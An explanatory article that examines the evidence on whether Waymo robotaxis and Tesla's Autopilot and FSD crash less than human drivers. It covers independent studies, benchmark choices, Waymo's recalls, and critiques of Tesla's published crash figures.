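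The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Human drivers compared | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | Waymo 88% lower | Waymo 92% lower |
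| Drivers of newer cars | Waymo 86% lower | Waymo 90% lower |

These percentages imply that people in newer cars had roughly 15 to 20% fewer claims than the average driver. The age of other people's cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo (2024) called the study "robust evidence" that it was not responsible for most of its collisions.

The main weakness is the estimate of human mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) points out that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drive each year, which may be inaccurate. An error of 20 or 30% is plausible, but the 88% reduction in the second study would disappear only if people drove about eight times as many miles as Swiss Re assumed.

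### How independent are the studies?

| | IIHS study | Swiss Re studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the analysis | IIHS | Swiss Re and Waymo staff |
| Waymo's crashes or claims | Waymo's reports to NHTSA, sorted by the IIHS | Waymo's liability claims |
| Waymo's mileage | Waymo | Waymo |
| Human crashes or claims | State police records | Swiss Re's insurance data |
| Human mileage | Federal estimates | Estimates for insured drivers |

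The Swiss Re studies were collaborations with Waymo, so they are not independent checks. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, is an author of both. Swiss Re also has its own interest in the technology. Its head of products, Luigi Di Lillo, said in 2023 that insurers could help "spur widespread adoption of this new technology". But the claims data for human drivers came from outside Waymo, which makes the studies more informative than if Waymo had supplied both sets of data.

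The IIHS judged Waymo's crashes itself and chose its own benchmark, but it has ties to the company. Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers, and Waymo lists the IIHS among its safety research partners. Neither tie is evidence that the result is wrong, and the IIHS made several choices unfavorable to Waymo, such as counting every "maybe".

Both organizations had to accept Waymo's mileage, but Waymo would have had to overstate it more than threefold to account for the 68% reduction that the IIHS found. The companies also supplied the narratives that the IIHS read, nearly all of which had redactions. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives and to require them to report monthly mileage for each location. They call their method of reading every report "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements,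 according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

Critics were complaining about the lack of outside research six months before the IIHS study appeared. For the Bloomberg article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several academics who were not persuaded by Waymo's record. Henry Liu, an engineering professor who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology center, said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

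*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* is a reply to Zipper in The Argument by a writer whose wife works at Google. The writer put Liu's complaint to Timothy Lee, a journalist who regularly reviews Waymo's crash reports. Lee couldn't think of any obvious crash data that Waymo should release but hadn't. He agreed that analysis by outsiders would be more credible, but said that "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS has since done such an analysis, at least for data through 2024. Liu also wanted controlled experiments that vary the weather and road conditions, but neither the IIHS nor Swiss Re ran any.

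Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics center, objects that nobody outside the company knows how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo cites an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance met industry standards. The crash rates are valid for the service as a whole however much the staff help, but outsiders can't tell how well the software would do without them.

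### Which human drivers are the right comparison?

The IIHS's benchmark, like Waymo's, includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo replies that comparing a new technology with existing traffic is normal, and that researchers did the same with electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if sober, attentive drivers had less than a fifth of the average injury-crash rate. Neither the IIHS nor Swiss Re measured that group's rate.

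Professional drivers are another possible benchmark, though Waymo says no public data allow a thorough comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. A report by Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program nevertheless attempted a comparison with New York's for-hire vehicles. According to a City Journal opinion piece that disputes the report's conclusions, the report gave Waymo's national rate as 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.15 for New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New Yorkers, and yellow cab drivers had more still, so professionals were not a harder standard to beat on this measure.

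The report's headline claim was that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury than the for-hire fleet, 0.014 per million miles against 0.009. Waymo's figure is based on three crashes, and the confidence intervals overlap. City Journal also found that the for-hire figure counted only injuries that threatened life or long-term disability, a much narrower group than the injuries police usually call serious. In the report's data, New York as a whole had 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, but the for-hire fleet had about one. This gap is hard to explain except by a difference in definitions, so the headline claim is weak. The injury comparison is stronger, although it compares cars in different cities.

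Liu objected that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use faster roads. The IIHS and Waymo both exclude freeways from their human benchmarks, which solves only part of the problem. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About 20% of the human drivers' crashes, but none of Waymo's, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. The IIHS could not adjust for this difference because it had no mileage by speed limit. Waymo's weighting by location should account for some of it. According to The Argument, San Francisco's streets are also more dangerous than the national average, so a benchmark from local streets is not necessarily easy to beat.

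### Do empty cars explain the low injury rate?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. An ordinary taxi always has a driver and has a passenger half the time, for an average of 1.5 people, while a robotaxi has only the passenger half the time, for an average of 0.5. Koopman would therefore expect a third as much harm to people inside a robotaxi, even if it crashed just as often.

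The IIHS data allow a rough test of this objection. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 had an injury or an outcome of unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes in occupied cars. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers would then fall from 75% to about 66%, counting unknown outcomes for both. The numbers are small, and the occupied cars may have had worse crashes for other reasons, but empty cars seem to account for a modest part of the reduction.

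In reply, Waymo points to its airbag figures, which do not depend on whether its cars are occupied. The IIHS's 68% figure also largely avoids the objection, because it includes crashes that injured nobody.

### One record for many versions of the software

Waymo's figures combine miles from every version of its software. Liu doubts that it is fair to compare a mixture of versions with human drivers, and Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. An update can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not reveal. "When you make a big change to software, you might find new problems," Koopman told Streetsblog in *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026).

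Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that it tests every release before using it. The yearly IIHS figures show no sign of a decline in safety. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, although the difference could be due to chance.

The argument about weak statistics was stronger when the fleet was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring self-driving cars, gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million miles through December 2025. By June 2026 it was 271.3 million, so the fleet was adding nearly 4 million miles a week. Over four weeks at that pace, Waymo would have about 10 injury crashes at its usual rate and 58 at its human benchmark rate. If an update made the whole fleet as dangerous as human drivers,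 a crash count restarted at the update would show it within weeks. Smaller changes would take longer to detect, and changes in the rate of very rare crashes much longer, but Waymo could now publish useful injury rates for each major release.

### Could safer cars still cause more crashes?

Zipper argues that crash rates per mile don't account for the effect of extra driving. If self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit, and it considers that much growth unrealistic.

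Neither calculation fits Waymo's case very well, because its measured advantage is much larger than 20% and the growth in total driving matters less than what its trips replace. With an injury-crash rate 82% below the benchmark, 100 Waymo miles carry about the same risk as 18 human-driven miles, so injury crashes fall only if more than 18 of every 100 Waymo miles replace human driving. Waymo's cars drive empty 42% of the time, according to City Journal, so roughly a third of the miles with passengers would have to replace car travel to reach that threshold. A trip that replaces a train ride adds risk, however well the robotaxi drives. When Streetsblog asked Waymo whether it had made any city safer overall, a company official said that it wanted to draw people out of their own cars, but offered no evidence of how many had switched.

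## What does a low crash rate leave out?

Waymo's injury-crash rate is below the human rate by much more than any dispute about method could explain. But it mostly reflects ordinary collisions on city streets. Deaths are too rare to affect it much, and the comparison excludes freeways. The rate also doesn't count a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

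*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were less deadly than human drivers. It uses the US death rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as the average human driver, and call its death rate per mile F, which is 0.0000000109. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without one is:

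(1 − F)ⁿ

This chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it falls to 5%, a record without deaths would be a surprising piece of luck for such a fleet, and a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is lower than F. Solving for n gives the distance:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Human drivers would average three deaths over about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

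Each death increases the distance the fleet must drive. After one death, it must drive until a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of one death or none over the same distance. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, that happens when e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05, or when m is about 4.74. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
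|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

These distances are only enough to show that the fleet's rate is below the human rate. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The calculation uses only a car's mileage and deaths, as if nothing else were known about it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that no company would launch a car without other grounds for confidence. The contributor's team calculated the extent to which driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Fewer miles may be enough under this method, but strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

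### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. However, at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars by the end of 2025. The Waymo did not start either crash.

In January 2025, a speeding Tesla ran into a line of cars, including an empty Waymo, waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco. A person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian. Another driver then struck the rider and left the scene.

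With two deaths, the requirement is 578 million miles. Waymo would reach that in about another year and a half at its recent pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, provided nobody else died. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had two or fewer deaths over the distance Waymo has driven so far about 43% of the time.

This test is rough. The RAND rate covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. The RAND rate also counts deaths. Counting the vehicles in fatal crashes instead, as Waymo's benchmarks do, would raise the human rate and shorten the distance Waymo needs. Excluding the two crashes because Waymo's cars did little to cause them would make a comparison with all human drivers unfair, since many of those drivers were also blameless.

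Waymo says it has not driven enough miles in the areas where it operates to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. It plans to report a result once it calculates that a real difference would be likely to show up. Committing to this in advance makes it harder for Waymo to publish just after a lucky stretch without a death.

Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes, but the result for deaths alone could be different.

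Waymo also cites a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests that Waymo's cars would not repeat the errors that kill people in Chandler, such as speeding. But the simulation can't reveal fatal errors that a human driver would be unlikely to make, because it reconstructed only crashes that humans had.

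### Snow, floods and new cities

None of the five areas in the published comparison gets much snow, so the data contain almost no snowy driving by either Waymo or human drivers. Waymo has since expanded to Denver, which has snowy winters. Most of the cities it now serves are missing from the results.

Waymo puts each new version of its software through an approval process, which it expects to produce similar results in new places. The record so far gives this some support, since Waymo's injury rate is well below the local benchmark in all five areas. But those areas have a lot in common, and rain has already caused trouble.

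In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had already tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA called these interim measures and noted that the full remedy was still in development.

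### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had driven on freeways for years before the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form on which companies notify the agency of a defect. It said its software had failed to recognize the construction zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo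 Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways again and recalled 3,871 cars. By June 29, the whole fleet had received an update meant to make the cars better at recognizing construction zones and to slow them down if they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, though Sataua says passenger rides resumed there in late July.

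The update did not solve the problem. Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo updated the software on November 6 to keep cars away from such lanes, but on November 9 three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless freeway service and testing on November 11, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and a car in San Francisco that tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. That car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

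Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

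Waymo says none of the recent incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have raised its crash rate even if the comparison had covered freeways. Human drivers also drive into construction zones by mistake, and without figures for how often they do it, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars are worse. The main argument for the restriction is that Waymo had already changed its software twice to keep cars out of closed lanes, and they kept driving in. A car at freeway speed could also kill several workers at once, so it would be dangerous to test a third fix by waiting to see whether a collision happens.

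### Why the cars drove past school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car set off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

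Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the existing feature would then make the car drive on to clear the road.

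The first known case happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided to issue a recall anyway. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

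NHTSA began looking into the problem in October 2025, and the NTSB opened an investigation of the Austin cases in January 2026. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix had worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, which suggests that the fix was incomplete or that the cars had another fault.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires a witness or a camera. The reply also suggests that citations continued for up to four months after the update. Outsiders can't easily check Waymo's record because no rule requires companies to report violations that don't end in a crash.

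### Blocked crews and mass stoppages

A driverless car will often stop when it meets a situation its software can't handle. This usually prevents a collision, but it can create other dangers, especially for emergency crews. In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis from Waymo and its rival Cruise got in the way of fire crews. Crash data leave out any delays this causes, even if a patient dies as a result.

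The problem is worse when many cars stop at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service and explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what they see. So many cars asked at the same time that the requests piled up. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which suggests that the software could usually handle them and that there were too few remote staff to answer the requests.

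Waymo says its crash figures account for the risk from stopped cars. If a robotaxi stops in the road and another vehicle runs into it, Waymo counts the crash, whoever was at fault, and the human benchmark includes similar crashes. This is a good answer to the charge that Waymo leaves out rear-end collisions with its stationary cars. But the figures don't cover a delayed fire engine, or a driver who swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits someone else, because the comparison leaves out vehicles that made no contact. The same rule applies to human drivers, but a power failure can make hundreds of Waymos stop and wait for instructions from the same office, which doesn't happen to human drivers.

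### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child, who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That difference matters a great deal to a child, and quick braking is probably one reason Waymo's rate of pedestrian injuries is so low.

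But the comparison takes the car's speed as given. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school might have been driving slower than 17 mph before the child appeared. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough for the place and time of day. The crash statistics include this as one pedestrian injury, and they can't show whether more cautious driving would have prevented it.

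### What did the recalls fix?

Robotaxi recalls rarely require taking cars to a workshop. Waymo owns its fleet and can update the software remotely, sometimes finishing before it files the recall paperwork. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall of mid-2026 as the company's sixth, so the two that followed in November bring the total to at least eight. These are the five most recent known recalls.

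| Filed with NHTSA | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Update finished on November 17, 2025; NHTSA is checking whether it worked |
| May 6, 2026 | Cars might not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps at first, with a full remedy to follow |
| July 2, 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Update finished on June 29, but cars entered closed lanes again from October |
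| November 19, 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a full remedy |
| November 19, 2026 | Cars misjudged manual traffic control at intersections | Update finished on November 6 |

The last recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules and follow instructions, which Waymo's cars have had trouble doing. Each of the two November recalls appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

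Waymo describes recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The number of recalls is indeed a poor measure of danger, since a company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will issue more recalls. Whether the remedies worked is more informative, and at least one of the five failed.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share their software, so a situation that confuses one of them will probably confuse the next one to arrive. Waymo's two filings on freeway lanes list 24 entries between April and November 2026, and at least 15 of them happened on just three days.

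This clustering also matters for Waymo's confidence intervals, which are calculated on the assumption that crashes happen independently. That assumption has been fair for most of its past crashes, many of which other drivers started. It would fail if an update introduced a dangerous fault, because that fault could cause many crashes within days. The published intervals account for chance variation under conditions like those of the past, but not for a serious mistake in the next release.

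Shared software has an advantage too. Once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every car, which is impossible with human drivers. Waymo did this within 13 days in the school-bus case. But an inadequate fix also reaches every car, and the company may believe for months that it has solved the problem.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault. Suppose one defect caused an extra injury crash every two weeks in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. That would add 26 crashes over 208 million miles in a year, or 0.125 per million miles. Waymo's injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.80 per million miles, moving it from 82% to 79% below the human benchmark. Anyone watching only the overall rate would barely notice the change, even though all 26 crashes had a single cause that engineers could have removed.

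US law requires a manufacturer to recall a product with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the product is safer overall than the alternatives. Air bags save thousands of lives, but when exploding inflators made by the supplier Takata killed people, regulators did not weigh those deaths against the lives that other air bags had saved.

Waymo argues more broadly that people would also die while waiting for perfect technology. It cites another RAND study, which modeled different launch dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis must become "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

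The RAND argument is a good reason not to ban robotaxis over a school-bus fault, but a much weaker reason to let them drive in conditions where they have a known fault, because a regulator can restrict driving in those conditions without stopping the rest of the service. After the freeway ban, Waymo's cars still provided more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

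## What do Tesla's published crash figures show?

Tesla has mostly published averages, and outsiders have spent years working out what underlies them, whereas anyone can recalculate Waymo's figures from public data. The claim that Tesla's supporters repeated most in the early years came from NHTSA, not Tesla.

### The 40% claim

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA (2017) looked for defects in 43,781 cars, identified none and closed the case in January 2017. The agency also wrote in its closing report that the crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Fortune (2017) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day.

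NHTSA had compared the rate of airbag crashes before and after Autosteer was installed, but it published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, asked for the data in February 2017, sued four months later and received it in November 2018. It then published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The agency's spreadsheet listed 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. By those figures, the rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

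The arithmetic was correct, but many miles were missing from the data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before the installation and the first one after it. For 8,881 cars these readings differed, and NHTSA counted the miles between them in neither the "before" nor the "after" period. Such a gap can make the crash rate appear to improve after installation.

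| | Actual miles | Crashes | Actual rate per million miles | Miles counted | Calculated rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 10 million | 10 | 1.0 | 6 million | 1.67 |
| After Autosteer | 30 million | 30 | 1.0 | 28 million | 1.07 |

In this example, the calculated crash rate falls by 36% even though Autosteer has no effect. In the real data, the uncounted miles were concentrated among cars with the least recorded driving before Autosteer, so the "before" rate was overstated most. Another 14,791 cars had neither mileage reading. NHTSA assumed that these cars came with Autosteer and put all their miles in the "after" period, even though the data listed three of their airbag crashes as happening before Autosteer was installed.

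Only 5,714 cars, or 13%, had an exact mileage recorded for the installation. Their crash rate rose by 59% afterward, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles.

That rise is poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. Insurance Journal (2019) noted that Quality Control Systems itself questioned the value and completeness of the data. When the firm fitted a statistical model to these cars, it found that driving farther made an airbag crash less likely, an implausible result that suggests something else was wrong with the records. NHTSA's rates also covered all driving after the installation, whether or not the driver was using Autosteer. The data therefore couldn't show whether Autosteer prevented or caused crashes, and there is no good reason to still cite the 40% figure.

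### One crash every 6.36 million miles

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in October 2018. It counted a crash when an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and it gave the average distance between crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot and compared this with one for every 702,000 miles in the United States as a whole, according to Collision Repair Mag. These figures equal 0.16 and 1.42 crashes per million miles.

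Tesla concluded that drivers using Autopilot were nine times less likely to crash. Nedelea (2025), in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*, noted that Tesla's figure earlier that year had been ten times. Electrek complained that the reports gave no crash counts or mileage. Without these data, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a confidence interval or tell whether a bad quarter was due to chance.

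The comparison with the whole country also reflects differences other than Autopilot. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where cars crash less often per mile. Few Tesla owners are under 25, the age group that crashes most. Teslas are also newer. Reuters reported an average age of 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 years for all US vehicles, many of which lack automatic emergency braking.

### Adjusting for roads and drivers

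In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads where it was used. He compared Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas that had active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, which step in briefly while a person drives.

Tesla did not publish its mileage by type of road, so Goodall used figures from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, about 93% of the Autopilot miles and 30% of the miles driven by hand were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. Goodall also used a study that had recorded the everyday driving of about 3,500 Americans. They drove 28% of their miles on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

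Goodall then asked what each rate would have been with the ordinary 28% share of freeway driving. If R is the reported crash rate and F is the share of miles on freeways, his method amounts to:

Adjusted rate = R × (0.28 + 2.01 × 0.72) ÷ (F + 2.01 × (1 − F))

For the first quarter of 2021, it gives these results.

| | Reported crashes per million miles | Share on freeways | Adjusted crashes per million miles |
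|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 0.239 | 93% | 0.386 |
| By hand, with active safety | 0.488 | 30% | 0.495 |
| Autopilot's difference | 51% lower | | 22% lower |

Across the eleven quarters that Goodall studied, adjusting the crash rates cut Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two of those quarters, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the rate for manual driving.

The remaining 10% is fragile because it depends on the figure of 2.01. *Article 39*, a dossier Tesla compiled to win European approval for FSD, implies a larger figure. In 2025, manually driven Teslas had airbag crashes about 3.5 times as often per mile off the highway as on it. Using 3.5 in Goodall's formula would make Autopilot's crash rate about a third higher than the rate for manual driving. This check is rough because the dossier covers later cars and defines highways more narrowly, but it shows that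 the quarterly reports can't establish whether Autopilot helped at all.

Goodall's adjustment for age affects the comparison between Tesla drivers and other Americans. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The increase was the same for Autopilot and manual driving because Goodall had no separate data on who used Autopilot.

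### The figures Tesla revised in 2023

Between January 5 and 8, 2023, Tesla replaced its past quarterly crash figures. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, recovered the old ones from an internet archive. Tesla said it made the changes because it had found duplicate events, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage records. The corrections lowered Autopilot's quarterly crash rates by 3.6% on average, with changes ranging from a 10.8% reduction to a 12.7% increase.

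Tesla made a bigger change to the baseline, combining its previously separate rates for driving with and without active safety features into one category for driving without Autopilot. These are the figures for the first quarter of 2021.

| Driving without Autopilot | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| With active safety, original figure | 0.488 |
| Without active safety, original figure | 1.022 |
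| Combined, revised figure | 1.016 |

A combined rate should fall between the two original rates, closer to the rate for the group that drove more miles. In most quarters, the revised figure was higher than both. It was also almost identical to the rate without active safety, which would suggest that hardly anyone drove with these features on. Yet automatic emergency braking switches on at the start of every drive in a Tesla, and Goodall cites a study of other cars in which owners had left 93% of such systems on.

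The revision made Autopilot look much better. In the original figures for that quarter, its crash rate was 51% below that of Teslas driven by hand with active safety. In the revised figures, it was 79% below that of all Teslas driven without Autopilot. Goodall considered whether Tesla had defined active safety unusually or left out some data, but could not tell from what the company had published.

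### How the FSD safety page counts crashes

In November 2025, Tesla introduced a page of figures for FSD (Supervised) alone. It improved on the quarterly reports by explaining its definitions and separating highways from other roads. A "major collision" is one in which the Tesla's airbags or other one-use restraints deploy. A "minor collision" is one in which they don't deploy but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts crashes regardless of blame, and it attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash.

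| Miles per major collision | Highways, November 2025 | All roads, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 8.9 million | 5.30 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety | 5.0 million | 2.18 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, without active safety | | 0.86 million |
| "US average" | 1.5 million | 0.66 million |

The highway figures come from *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), and the later ones from Teslarati (2026) and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The February figures put FSD at eight times the US average. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers by November 2026.

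Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who also criticized Waymo's statistics, used the highway figures to show how much FSD's apparent advantage depends on the baseline. FSD's 8.9 million miles per crash is 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. But a Tesla owner deciding whether to turn on FSD would otherwise drive the same car with its active safety features working. Teslas driven that way average 5 million miles per crash, so FSD's figure is only about 1.8 times as high.

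### Tow trucks and airbags

Tesla calculates the US average from two federal sources. It divides the total mileage of all US vehicles, about 3.3 trillion miles a year, by the roughly 5 million vehicles involved in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. The crash data come from a federal sample.

Many cars need a tow even when no airbag deploys. The federal figure also includes every vehicle in a tow-away crash, even one that was driven away. If a pickup rear-ends a sedan, the sedan is towed and no airbag deploys, both vehicles count toward the US average. If both had been Teslas, Tesla would have counted no major collisions.

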